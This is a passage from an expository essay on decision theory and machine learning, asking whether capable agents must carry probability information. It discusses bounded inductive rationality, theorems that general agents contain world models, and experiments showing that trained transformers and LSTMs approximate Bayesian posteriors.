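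In this case it is hard to deny that the weights are explicit probabilities, because the agent stores them, revises them by Bayes' rule and uses them to calculate her forecast. She needn't believe that any of the experts is right, since the guarantee holds even if all three are wrong, as they are when the true share of sick patients is 40%. But Bayesians often calculate with models they know to be false, so she differs from them more in why she trusts the calculation than in the calculation itself.

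The case is weaker for the clinic's four policies. "Treat always" is a policy, not a claim about how many patients are sick, so it has no posterior probability. The learning rate also depends on how many patients the clinic expects to see, which isn't evidence about the disease. Still, an observer could find hypotheses that fit the weights. In the run of 1,000 patients, each sick patient multiplies the weight of "treat always" relative to "treat never" by 1.11, and each healthy one multiplies it by 0.979. A Bayesian comparing the hypotheses that 17.6% and 15.8% of patients are sick would change her odds by the same factors. Both percentages are close to the treatment threshold of 1/6, and they would be closer if the clinic planned for more patients. These are only as-if probabilities, because nobody at the clinic has considered either hypothesis. The clinic also doesn't use them to maximise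 expected utility, since it draws its policy at random.

### Bounded inductive rationality

All these theories leave out a limitation that every real agent has. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows every logical and mathematical truth that bears on her choice (logical omniscience). Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. A logically omniscient agent knows the digit. The only option standard theory gives everyone else is to calculate it, which nobody can do. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, but the laws of probability don't allow a credence of 1/2 in a mathematical truth.

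Omniscience can also lead to contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option in this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew which option she would choose would know what both were worth, and would then choose the option she knew she would not choose.

Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for agents who face a long series of decisions and collect a reward between 0 and 1 after each. In every round, the agent picks an option and states an estimate of her reward. She also has a list of hypotheses, which are procedures that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for it. She must meet two conditions:

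- In the long run, her estimates don't exceed her rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must have good grounds for rejecting it. She has to keep testing it by taking the options it recommends, and its total shortfall (promised rewards minus actual ones) must grow without limit.

They show that an agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the reward. For example, a hypothesis that has a balance of 0.7 and promises 0.9 bids 0.7. If it wins and the reward is 0.5, its balance falls to 0.5, so it can't bid as much next time. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. The total allowance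 per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run.

Suppose the agent chooses repeatedly between a sure reward x, which varies from round to round, and a distant digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x. The reward always matches this promise, so from some point on the agent must estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, their average over the tests will be about 1/2, which meets this promise too, so the agent's estimates must eventually also be at least about 1/2. These estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it has to earn that much. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

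The same reasoning gives their result about lotteries. Suppose that in every round one option is a lottery that the agent can easily identify and whose expected reward she can easily compute, and that the draws are independent. Then, with probability 1, her long-run average reward will be at least the average of those expected rewards. If all her options are such lotteries, she comes to choose the one with the highest expected reward. A parallel theorem gives the same guarantee for payoffs that are fixed in advance but that she lacks the computing power to predict, like the digits of π. Maximising expected reward therefore follows from the standard where expectations are available, rather than defining it.

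An agent like this doesn't need to store a probability for any state of the world. Her estimate of 1/2 for a digit encodes the probability that it is 1, but she uses it only to compare rewards. Some of the hypotheses may calculate probabilities internally, and she will follow them if the rewards they promise arrive, but she treats them like any other hypothesis. Something like a prior remains. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the list of hypotheses to the possibilities that a Bayesian's prior allows. In their example of an allowance, hypotheses near the top of the list receive more, so somebody's view of what is worth trying first affects the agent's early choices.

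They reject regret as a standard because it depends on what the agent would have earned from options she didn't take. Suppose a predictor sets the payoffs of two options according to p, the probability that she chooses the first. The first pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. If she always takes the first, she earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. If she always takes the second, she has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret would lose her two thirds of her reward. The example depends on payoffs that respond to her own policy. Hedge's guarantee doesn't ensure good results with such payoffs, and the example wouldn't apply to a clinic whose patients fall ill regardless of its plans.

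The guarantees of bounded inductive rationality hold only in the limit. An agent can satisfy both conditions and still choose badly for the first million rounds, and she need not treat the first digit of π she meets as an even bet. A physician who must decide today whether to treat one patient would therefore get no advice from the theory. Under the theory, the agent also maximises the reward of her current decision, regardless of how that decision affects later ones.

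## Whether good performance requires probability information inside the agent

The nurse with a card, the clinic that averages its losses and the agent that auctions its choices can all do well without calculating a probability for any state of the world. Yet an observer can recover the posterior from the clinic's averages. This may be peculiar to the example, or it may be that any agent that performs well enough has to carry probability information somewhere, whether or not it computes with it. Several researchers have recently proved that agents must carry such information if they succeed at a wide enough range of tasks.

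### What a belief state is enough for

The older results concern agents that never see the state of their environment directly. Such an agent can keep a belief state, which is its posterior over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done so far. Suppose a patient returns to the clinic each week. Without treatment a sick patient stays sick, and a healthy one falls sick within a week with probability 0.1. After a positive test the physician's credence that he is sick is 0.692. A week later, before any new test, it is 0.692 + 0.308 × 0.1 = 0.723. If the new test is negative, Bayes' rule lowers it to 0.225. In general, after act a and observation o,

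new b(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over the old states s,

where b(s) is the probability that the belief state gives to state s.

The physician can now discard the old results, because what happens next depends on whether the patient is sick today, and his record is relevant to that only through the 0.225. Two patients with different records but the same belief state have the same chances of each outcome under any course of treatment, so the same course is best for both. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that an exact belief state is enough to predict future observations and to compute the best achievable value for any reward that depends on the hidden state, provided the agent also knows how states change and how they produce observations and rewards.

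That shows a belief state is sufficient for optimal control, but not that it is necessary. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical proofs are constructive. They show how to build an optimal agent around a belief state, but not whether every optimal agent needs one. The physician treats anyone whose probability of disease is above 1/6, so for today's decision she could replace each belief state with "above" or "below".

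How much an agent has to remember depends on the decisions it still has to make, so those two words might not be enough for her next week. Suppose the drug is out of stock, one patient's probability of disease is 0.225 and another's is 0.9, and both test negative a week later. The first probability falls to 0.046 and the second to 0.529, so she should now treat only the second patient. If she recorded only "above" for both, she can't tell which patient that is.

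### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem establishes much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby took this fixed assignment of acts to states to be the model.

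A fixed assignment can give every state the same act. In a district where 90% of patients with the symptoms are sick, the clinic's best policy is to treat them all. The rule "treat" would be a model of the patients by Conant and Ashby's criterion, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. A more convincing theorem has to be about tasks on which no constant policy performs well.

### Either-or goals

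Richens and colleagues set such tasks. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and every state can be reached from every other. The transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that an act in one state leads to another, are fixed. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and a history as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to repair a machine in ten steps or else find an engineer.

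An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are coherent. They define a world model as an approximation to the transition probabilities.

Suppose a drug cures a patient within a week with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is to give the drug to 50 patients and see either at most r of them cured or more than r. It has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first act, say by pressing one of two buttons. Nothing it does afterwards can change the odds, so it should commit to the more likely outcome.

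| r | Probability of at most r cures | Probability of more than r cures | Better commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.223 | 0.777 | More than 12 |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | More than 14 |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | At most 15 |
| 18 | 0.859 | 0.141 | At most 18 |

A perfect agent switches branches when r reaches 15, the median number of cures. An observer can set it the goal for every r from 0 to 50, see where it switches, divide 15 by 50, and conclude that the drug works about 30% of the time. The observer doesn't have to look inside the agent or watch any patients.

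An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.1, an agent that doesn't randomise can commit to the less likely branch only if that branch is at least 0.9 times as probable as the other, which means a probability of at least 0.474. Branches are that evenly matched only when r is close to the average number of cures. By a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, r must then lie within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. This gives the error bound in the theorem,

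error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p is the true transition probability and n is the depth. Each patient adds two sub-goals, giving the drug and seeing the outcome, and the opening commitment adds one, so 50 patients make a depth of 101. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 the bound is √(0.42/90), or 0.068. The bound is cautious in this case. The table has no less likely branch with a probability as high as 0.474, and the same is true for every other r, so this agent has to make all the choices that a perfect one would.

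The bound tightens as goals get deeper, even for poor agents. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 still reveals the probability to within about 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the drug cured one patient in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 would be 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so such an agent need not have learned anything useful about the cure rate.

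Agents that pursue only immediate results also don't need to contain transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met immediately after the first act, even an optimal agent's choices give no bounds on those probabilities. The agent has to know which act is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The clinic's nurse is in a similar position, since she makes one decision per patient and the loss follows at once.

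For longer goals, they conclude that any agent, even one trained by model-free methods, must learn a world model to become general. Suppose a clinic learns the 51 either-or goals by trial and error, keeping an average success rate for each button under each goal. It never estimates the drug's chance of working. But once its averages are accurate, its preferred button changes at r = 15, and an observer can work out from this that the drug's chance of working is 0.3.

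Richens and colleagues can recover the environment's actual probabilities only because they assume that the agent succeeds. The as-if probabilities attributed using Savage's theorem need not match the world. An observer can sometimes fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

They also ran a simulation with 20 states and 5 acts, using agents that failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

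### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons never switches cleanly from one to the other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could toss a fair coin for every r and carry no information about the drug. One of the two branches must come true, so the coin succeeds half the time whatever the drug does, and this is always at least half of the best achievable rate.

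With a failure rate of 0.1, an agent must press the better button more than half the time whenever the better branch has a probability above 0.556. The observer looks for the largest r at which the agent still presses "more than r" at least as often as "at most r". For 50 patients and a true probability of 0.3, Cifuentes's bound on the error is 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

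Far fewer goals can be enough. Cifuentes also considers goals with two sequences, such as "one cure" or "a run of s failures". If the drug works with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have probability 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers committing to three failures over one cure, but one cure over four failures. From those two choices alone, we can infer that the drug's chance of working is between 0.276 and 0.318.

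Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so after its first act the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts without noticing. It needs knowledge only for its opening commitment, but the right commitment still depends on the transition probability. He calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and says it depends on the goals referring to hidden states, which lets the agent achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not have to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

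### Turning predictions into bets

Nayebi avoids goals about hidden states by asking the agent to bet on future observations. Each test consists of a sequence of acts and an event that might follow, such as "give the drug twice, and the next two test results are negative". The agent bets yes or no before acting. Nayebi also requires less competence than Richens and colleagues do, since the agent's regret only has to be low on average over the tests.

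Regret here is normalised, which means it is the shortfall in the chance of winning as a fraction of the best achievable chance. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. Betting yes wins with probability 0.8 and betting no with probability 0.2. An agent that bets no with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret is 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w. For an event of any probability p, let m be the distance between p and 1/2. Then

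regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

One can also use this equation to limit how often an agent bets wrongly, given its regret. If an agent's average regret is 0.03 on bets with probabilities of 0.8 or more, or 0.2 or less, it makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. Near an even chance, regret is a much weaker guide to how often the agent bets wrongly, because an agent that always bet the wrong way on events with a probability of 0.51 would have a regret of only 0.039.

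Nayebi requires the tests to include enough clearly likely events and enough clearly unlikely ones. Otherwise an agent could pass by always betting yes, which is how a constant policy could count as a good regulator. On such tests, an agent with low regret must contain something that separates the likely events from the unlikely ones.

### Merging two histories

The same equation shows how forgetting can reduce performance. Suppose two patients look the same today, but an event next week has a probability of 0.8 given the first patient's record and 0.2 given the second's. An agent whose memory merges the two records has to bet the same way on both patients.

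| Bet on both patients | Regret, first patient | Regret, second patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| No | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Fair coin | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

No other way of mixing the bets does better, because raising the chance of being right about one patient lowers it equally for the other. If such merged pairs come up in a tenth of the agent's cases, its average regret is at least 0.0375. An agent with lower average regret must therefore merge such pairs in less than a tenth of its cases. This is Nayebi's memory theorem, and it holds for every agent whose choices depend on the past only through its memory.

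To meet this condition, the agent's memory only has to distinguish the two patients. A red sticker on one file would be enough, so the memory need not contain 0.8, 0.2 or any other number. A logbook of every past result also satisfies the theorem. The planner who keeps a prior of 0.2 and writes down each test result declines to update but never merges two records, so the theorem counts only against agents that forget.

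The theorem does not require a posterior over hidden states either. The agent has to track only the differences that matter for predicting observations, so it never needs to distinguish hidden states that always lead to the same observations. In a related result, Nayebi proves that if two agents' regret tends to zero on the same tests, and neither agent's memory draws distinctions beyond the clear-cut ones that the tests reward, then both agents sort histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently.

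### Even odds and many odds

An observer can perhaps recover very little of the actual probability from bets at even odds. Nayebi gives an example in which a hidden fact, fixed at the start, determines whether the agent will see zeros for ever or ones for ever. Zeros have probability r, which is above 1/2. The agent should bet yes on any event that includes the run of zeros, because its probability is r or 1, and no on any other event, because its probability is 1 − r or 0. The best bets are the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so even an agent that plays perfectly reveals only that zeros are more likely than ones.

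An observer can estimate the event's probability by varying the odds. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, much like the physician who compared a bet on a patient with a bet on a spinner. Suppose the observer offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the event has a probability of 0.83, a perfect agent turns down the first eight lotteries to bet on the event, but takes the last two. The observer's estimate is the share of lotteries the agent turned down, here 0.8.

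For K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that

average squared error ≤ 2 · (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

A perfect agent with ten lotteries reveals the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. With a hundred lotteries, this bound falls to 0.005. If the average regret is 0.005, the bound for ten lotteries rises to about 0.11. With a single lottery at even odds, the bound is 0.5, so the agent may reveal almost nothing about the probabilities.

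Changing the stakes of an ordinary decision has the same effect as these lotteries, so they are less artificial than they look. The clinic's treatment threshold is H/(10 + H), where H is the loss from treating a healthy patient. Suppose H varies with the drug, and consider patients with one positive test.

| Loss from treating a healthy patient | Treatment threshold | Best act at 0.692 |
|---|---|---|
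| 2 | 0.167 | Treat |
| 10 | 0.500 | Treat |
| 15 | 0.600 | Treat |
| 30 | 0.750 | Withhold |
| 60 | 0.857 | Withhold |

A nurse who gets all five right shows that the posterior lies between 0.60 and 0.75. Her card encodes this range, even if the ministry filled it in by trial and error. The card for a single drug, with H = 2, encodes only that the posterior is above 1/6.

Nayebi shows that an agent can choose perfectly on all his tests of transition probabilities without holding any information about what would have happened in a particular case under a different act. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The same patients might recover either way, or the drug might cure exactly those who would otherwise stay sick and harm the rest. Each act has the same probability of success under both possibilities. Nayebi's argument uses a pair of models like these.

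### Tasks that need less than a posterior

An agent must encode more when the stakes vary, but it can still do without most of the posterior in some very large families of tasks. In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), Meng, Austin and Achim study an agent with two acts, each of which ends at an uncertain point on a plane. The loss is the squared distance from that point to a goal point. There are infinitely many possible goals, and the agent doesn't know its goal in advance.

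Write Y for the point where an act ends and g for the goal. The expected loss is the average of |Y|² − 2g·Y + |g|². The last term is the same for both acts, so it cancels when the agent compares them:

difference in expected loss = κ − 2 · (g₁d₁ + g₂d₂).

Here κ is the difference between the two acts' average squared distances from the origin, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between their average coordinates. These three numbers determine which act is better for each goal on the plane.

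Suppose a sailor can choose between two sail settings. With the first, an unknown current will leave the boat either at the harbour or 4 km east of it, with equal probability. With the second, the boat will certainly end up 2 km east and 1 km north of the harbour. Then κ = 8 − 5 = 3, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = −1, so the first setting is better whenever the mooring is more than 1.5 km south of the harbour.

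Now suppose that the first setting would leave the boat 2 km east and either 2 km north or 2 km south. This is a very different belief about the current, but it gives the same three numbers and the same best choice for every possible mooring. A sailor who remembered only the three numbers would choose just as well, although nobody could tell from them which of the two beliefs was right.

Meng and colleagues checked this in a simulated physical system with a hidden orientation. In each of two sets of trials, the three numbers led to the same act as the full posterior for all 38,400 combinations of history and goal. Average positions alone led to a different act in about half a percent of combinations, because two acts with the same average can differ in how widely their results spread. Uncertainty about the orientation often didn't affect the choice of act. When two orientations fitted the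 observations, they called for different acts in only about three in ten cases.

Three is the minimum for agents that compute the exact difference in loss by a formula of this kind, if the goals and histories are varied enough. Meng and colleagues don't claim this minimum applies to agents that only have to choose correctly. With one fixed goal, for instance, a single mark indicating the better act would be enough.

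The three numbers are still probability information, since they are differences between averages taken under the posterior, but they contain much less information than the full posterior. In the clinic, the difference in expected loss between treating and withholding is enough to recover the full posterior, because there are only two hidden states. That difference is 2 − 12p, so anyone who knows the formula can solve for p. With two hundred possible diseases, the same difference would leave the probabilities of most of them undetermined.

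### Whether encoded information is enough

None of these theorems shows that an agent has explicit probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses one to plan. For example, the clinic that learned 51 either-or goals by trial and error has a table of success rates for buttons. The observer, not the clinic, finds the switch at 15 and divides by 50 to get 0.3. One could object that the 0.3 belongs to the observer's method as much as to the clinic.

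This objection is right about explicit probabilities, and the theorems are not evidence that capable agents are Bayesians inside. But the information in the table does affect performance, because it is contained in the clinic's choices. Somebody could burn the case files in the nurse's cabinet without affecting any patient, but if the clinic lost the information in the table, so that its switch no longer depended on how well the drug works, it would begin to fail at some of the goals.

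Since the policy determines the transition probabilities to within the error bound, Richens and colleagues describe learning one as "informationally equivalent" to learning the other. A clinic without enough data to estimate the drug's chance of working therefore can't reliably choose the right button for every r, by any method. This limits what an agent without an explicit model can achieve, even though the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent organises the information.

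### Whether the goals presuppose the answer

A more serious worry is that the result may depend on the choice of tasks. An either-or goal about the number of cures is in effect a question about the probability of a cure, and Nayebi's tests are explicitly bets. If an agent correctly answers 51 questions whose answers depend only on one number, we should expect to be able to work out that number from the answers. Cifuentes nearly concedes this when he observes that his goals are independent of the world apart from the one transition probability, and that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic that determines which branch is more likely.

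One reply is that the theorems assume generality. An agent that can pursue any sequence of sub-goals can pursue these too, without special training. Richens and colleagues add that their proof needs only a small set of goals and that many other sets would probably also work. This reply is good for agents that really are that general. It is weaker for agents built for a particular job, which may be excellent at that job and very bad at betting on the number of cures among 50 patients.

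A better reply is that ordinary tasks often contain such bets without anyone designing them. The maintenance robot must compare its chance of repairing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer. If repairs vary in difficulty and engineers are sometimes far away, the robot faces something like the series of lotteries, and it can't choose well across all of them unless its policy reflects how likely each repair is to work. The clinic with five drugs is a smaller example, and neither task needs a goal that mentions probability.

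How much information an agent must carry therefore depends on how much its tasks vary. Nayebi accepts this. "Necessity is task-relative", he writes, and no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test. This removes the suggestion that competence by itself requires probabilities. In the clinic with one test and fixed losses, the agent needs only one act for each result, which the nurse's card provides. If the losses change from patient to patient, a card that still gives the best act must be detailed enough for somebody to read the posterior from it, to within the gaps between the thresholds.

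## What experiments find inside trained networks, people and animals

The necessity theorems leave open whether real agents compute with the probabilities that an observer can recover from their policies. Researchers can investigate this directly in artificial neural networks, where they can read and change every number. With people and animals, they mostly have to infer the answer from choices.

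### How training can produce Bayesian forecasts

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. In memory-based meta-learning, a network that has a memory trains on many related tasks. Its weights then stay fixed, so it adapts to each new task only through changes in its memory. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that this training makes a network behave like a Bayesian, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

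Suppose a trainer picks a district at random, where the share of sick patients is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and shows the network the district's patients one at a time. Before each patient, the network forecasts the probability that the patient is sick. Its penalty is the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The trainer later clears the network's memory and picks another district. The network never sees the true share for any district.

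Now take all the training districts whose first three patients were sick, sick and healthy. In 60% of them, the fourth patient is sick. If the network forecasts q after this history, its average penalty is

−0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give the same forecast, (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). The training data do the work of Bayes' rule here. Districts with many sick patients produce this history more often, so they make up more of the sample, in exactly the proportions of the posterior. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered".

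The prior therefore comes from the trainer's choice of districts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) similarly distinguishes two stages. During training, the network must learn the prior and the kind of process that generates the data. Afterwards, it must infer the particulars of a new case from the observations it is given.

To forecast well, the network must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different forecasts. In this example, it needs to remember only the numbers of sick and healthy patients. Ortega and colleagues argue that training shapes how the memory changes so that it revises such summaries, and the network updates "without computing the (typically intractable) Bayesian updates explicitly". Their argument assumes that training finds the best possible network and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. The argument determines the network's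 forecasts, but many internal arrangements could produce them.

### Whether a network and a Bayesian can simulate each other

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim about internal structure. They trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all with known Bayes-optimal solutions. The networks were LSTMs, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next. Each task lasted 20 steps, and the team repeated the training ten times. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

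The team then treated both agents as machines that move from state to state as observations arrive. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be matched to a state of the first in a way that preserves the transitions between states and the outputs. Two machines that can simulate each other carry out equivalent computations, even if they store information differently.

The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks didn't always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because the networks kept unnecessary distinctions. A Bayesian forecasting coin tosses is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. A network might have a separate state for each sequence. Both network states can be mapped to the Bayesian's single state, but that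 state can't be mapped back to both because it doesn't record the order of the tosses.

In the bandit tasks, however, the states of an untrained network with random weights often translated into the Bayesian's states about as well as those of a trained one. This is probably because a large random network maps each history to a distinct state, which preserves a complete record of the past. The translator, itself a neural network, could learn to compute the Bayesian's counts from that record. The information can therefore be in the states without the network using it, so Mikulik and colleagues had to compare outputs as well as states. Even that comparison covers only tasks simple enough to have known exact solutions.

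### Transformers and exact posteriors

Most later work studies transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks where memorising the answers was impossible and the researchers could calculate the correct posterior at every step.

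In one task, a secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. A transformer sees some of the pairs and forecasts the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and each should get a probability of 1/4, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. Over 2,000 new codes, the transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. However, the task doesn't require weighing conflicting evidence, because a network can get the correct probabilities by listing the used outputs and spreading its forecast evenly over the rest.

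In a second, harder task, a hidden state changes at random and produces noisy signals, like a patient who may fall sick between weekly tests. Each sequence begins with its own randomly chosen probabilities for the changes and the signals, so the network has to combine numbers it has never seen together. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50.

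Agarwal and colleagues take this smooth rise as strong evidence that the network learned a general procedure instead of one tailored to 20 steps. The error is still small at 50 steps, though almost 400 times larger than at 20, so the procedure is an approximation. They also trained a version with attention disabled in the last two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, complete uncertainty among five possibilities is 2.32 bits. Near-perfect accuracy at 20 steps therefore doesn't show that a network will keep tracking the posterior on longer sequences.

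Other designs did worse on some tasks. The last column below shows a task in which the network reads a list of paired items and later has to name the partner of one of them.

| Network | Error on secret codes (bits) | Error on hidden states (bits) | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

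This comparison uses different transformers from the ones with the smaller errors above. Mamba compresses the past into a running state, and each input affects how that state changes. A multilayer perceptron receives the whole sequence at once and has no attention or memory.

The LSTM's failure qualifies the earlier success of Mikulik and colleagues, who used the same design on tasks where a simple count or average summarised the past. When the hidden state changes over time, the network has to account for possible changes between observations as well as revise its belief after each one. All these networks were trained on a penalty that only the Bayesian forecast minimises, but some still didn't learn to produce that forecast. The evidence doesn't establish Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that LSTMs can't do this kind of inference, since a different training procedure might have succeeded.

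Their main comparisons concern a network's forecasts. They say their central claim is about the function from inputs to outputs, so it is still an as-if claim.

### Which prior a network has learned

Networks with different beliefs can also make the same forecast. Suppose one network assigns probability 1 to half the patients being sick, and another has a uniform prior over the share who are sick. Both forecast a 0.5 probability that the first patient is sick. After observing one sick patient, the first network still forecasts 0.5 for the next patient, while the second forecasts 2/3.

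Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, reveal such differences by having a transformer continue a sequence with its own forecasts. In the clinic example, the network forecasts a patient's result, they draw a result at random from that forecast, the network forecasts the next patient's, and so on for a long run. The share of sick patients in the run counts as one draw from the network's beliefs about the district. Over many long runs, the shares would all be close to 50% if the network were certain of that rate, and spread evenly between 0 and 100% if it had a uniform prior.

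Aswadi and colleagues tried this on a transformer trained on sequences of zeros and ones, with every share of ones equally likely. When the network generated sequences from an empty start, their shares of ones were spread almost evenly, as the prior requires. When it continued from 32 symbols containing 5 ones, the shares closely matched the exact posterior, whose average is 6/34, or about 0.18. So the network's forecasts fit both the right prior and the right updating. But the method uses only the network's outputs, so the prior it recovers is an as-if probability. The method alone can't establish that the network has "internalized" beliefs, as they put it.

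Transformers also depart systematically from the Bayes-optimal forecast. Suppose the trainer uses only two districts, with 10% and 50% sick. After one sick patient and two healthy ones, a Bayesian who knows this gives the 50% district a probability of 0.61 and forecasts 0.34 for the next patient. Someone with a uniform prior over all possible shares would forecast 0.40. The forecast of 0.34 is optimal for the training data, and a network can make it by memorising the two districts.

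Earlier experiments had found that networks memorise their training tasks when there are few of them. As the number of tasks grows, networks shift to forecasts that suit a broad prior, even though memorising would still give a lower expected penalty in training. With an intermediate number, a network may approach the broad prior first and drift back to memorising as training continues. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both patterns with their method. When there are enough tasks, the network's forecasts are close to Bayes-optimal under the broad prior but not under the distribution it trained on. This is often an advantage, because new tasks are seldom copies of old ones. Calling a network or a physician "Bayesian" therefore requires stating the prior.

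Reading a prior from imaginary runs only makes sense if the network's forecasts are consistent with each other. One requirement is the martingale property: the current forecast must equal the average of the network's possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. After seeing one sick patient among three, a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts 0.4. Another sick patient would raise this to 0.5, and a healthy one would lower it to 0.333. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.4, which matches the current forecast. If a model instead moved to 0.6 after a sick patient and 0.35 after a healthy one, the average would be 0.45, and no prior could explain its forecasts.

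Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply this test to large language models. The test is useful because it doesn't require knowing the model's prior, which would be impossible to write down for a model trained on much of the internet. A model that fails it on data whose order doesn't matter can't be conditionalising on any fixed prior. A model that passes might still have a bad prior, or might not be calculating anything like a posterior.

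### Decoding a belief and then changing it

To look beyond a network's outputs, researchers train a simple decoder to predict the posterior from its internal activity. The decoder may succeed even if the network doesn't compute the posterior itself. For example, if the network stores raw counts of what it has seen, the decoder might work out the posterior from them, so it helps to test for stored counts as well.

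*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines a vector, or list of numbers, that summarises the current task inside a transformer. The vector might hold a compressed posterior over possible tasks or statistics about pairs of symbols in the sequence. The researchers compared how well simple decoders could recover each from the vector. Across the settings they tried, it held no more information about the pair statistics than they would expect if it represented the posterior. They conclude that it does represent the posterior. The result rules out the pair statistics as an explanation, but not every other summary that a network could use.

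A stronger test is to change the decoded belief and see whether the network's forecasts change as probability theory requires. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) did this in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, using 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each. The networks read groups of three symbols, a parent and two children. The parent is equally likely to be plus or minus, and each child matches it with a fixed probability. Within each group, the symbols come in random order, so the network often reads one or both children first and has to forecast the rest.

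Suppose that probability is 0.8. After one plus child, the odds that the parent is plus are 4 to 1. After two, they are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. If the two children disagree, the odds are even. Each plus child therefore adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, and each minus child subtracts the same amount.

The networks had a roundabout way of keeping this tally:

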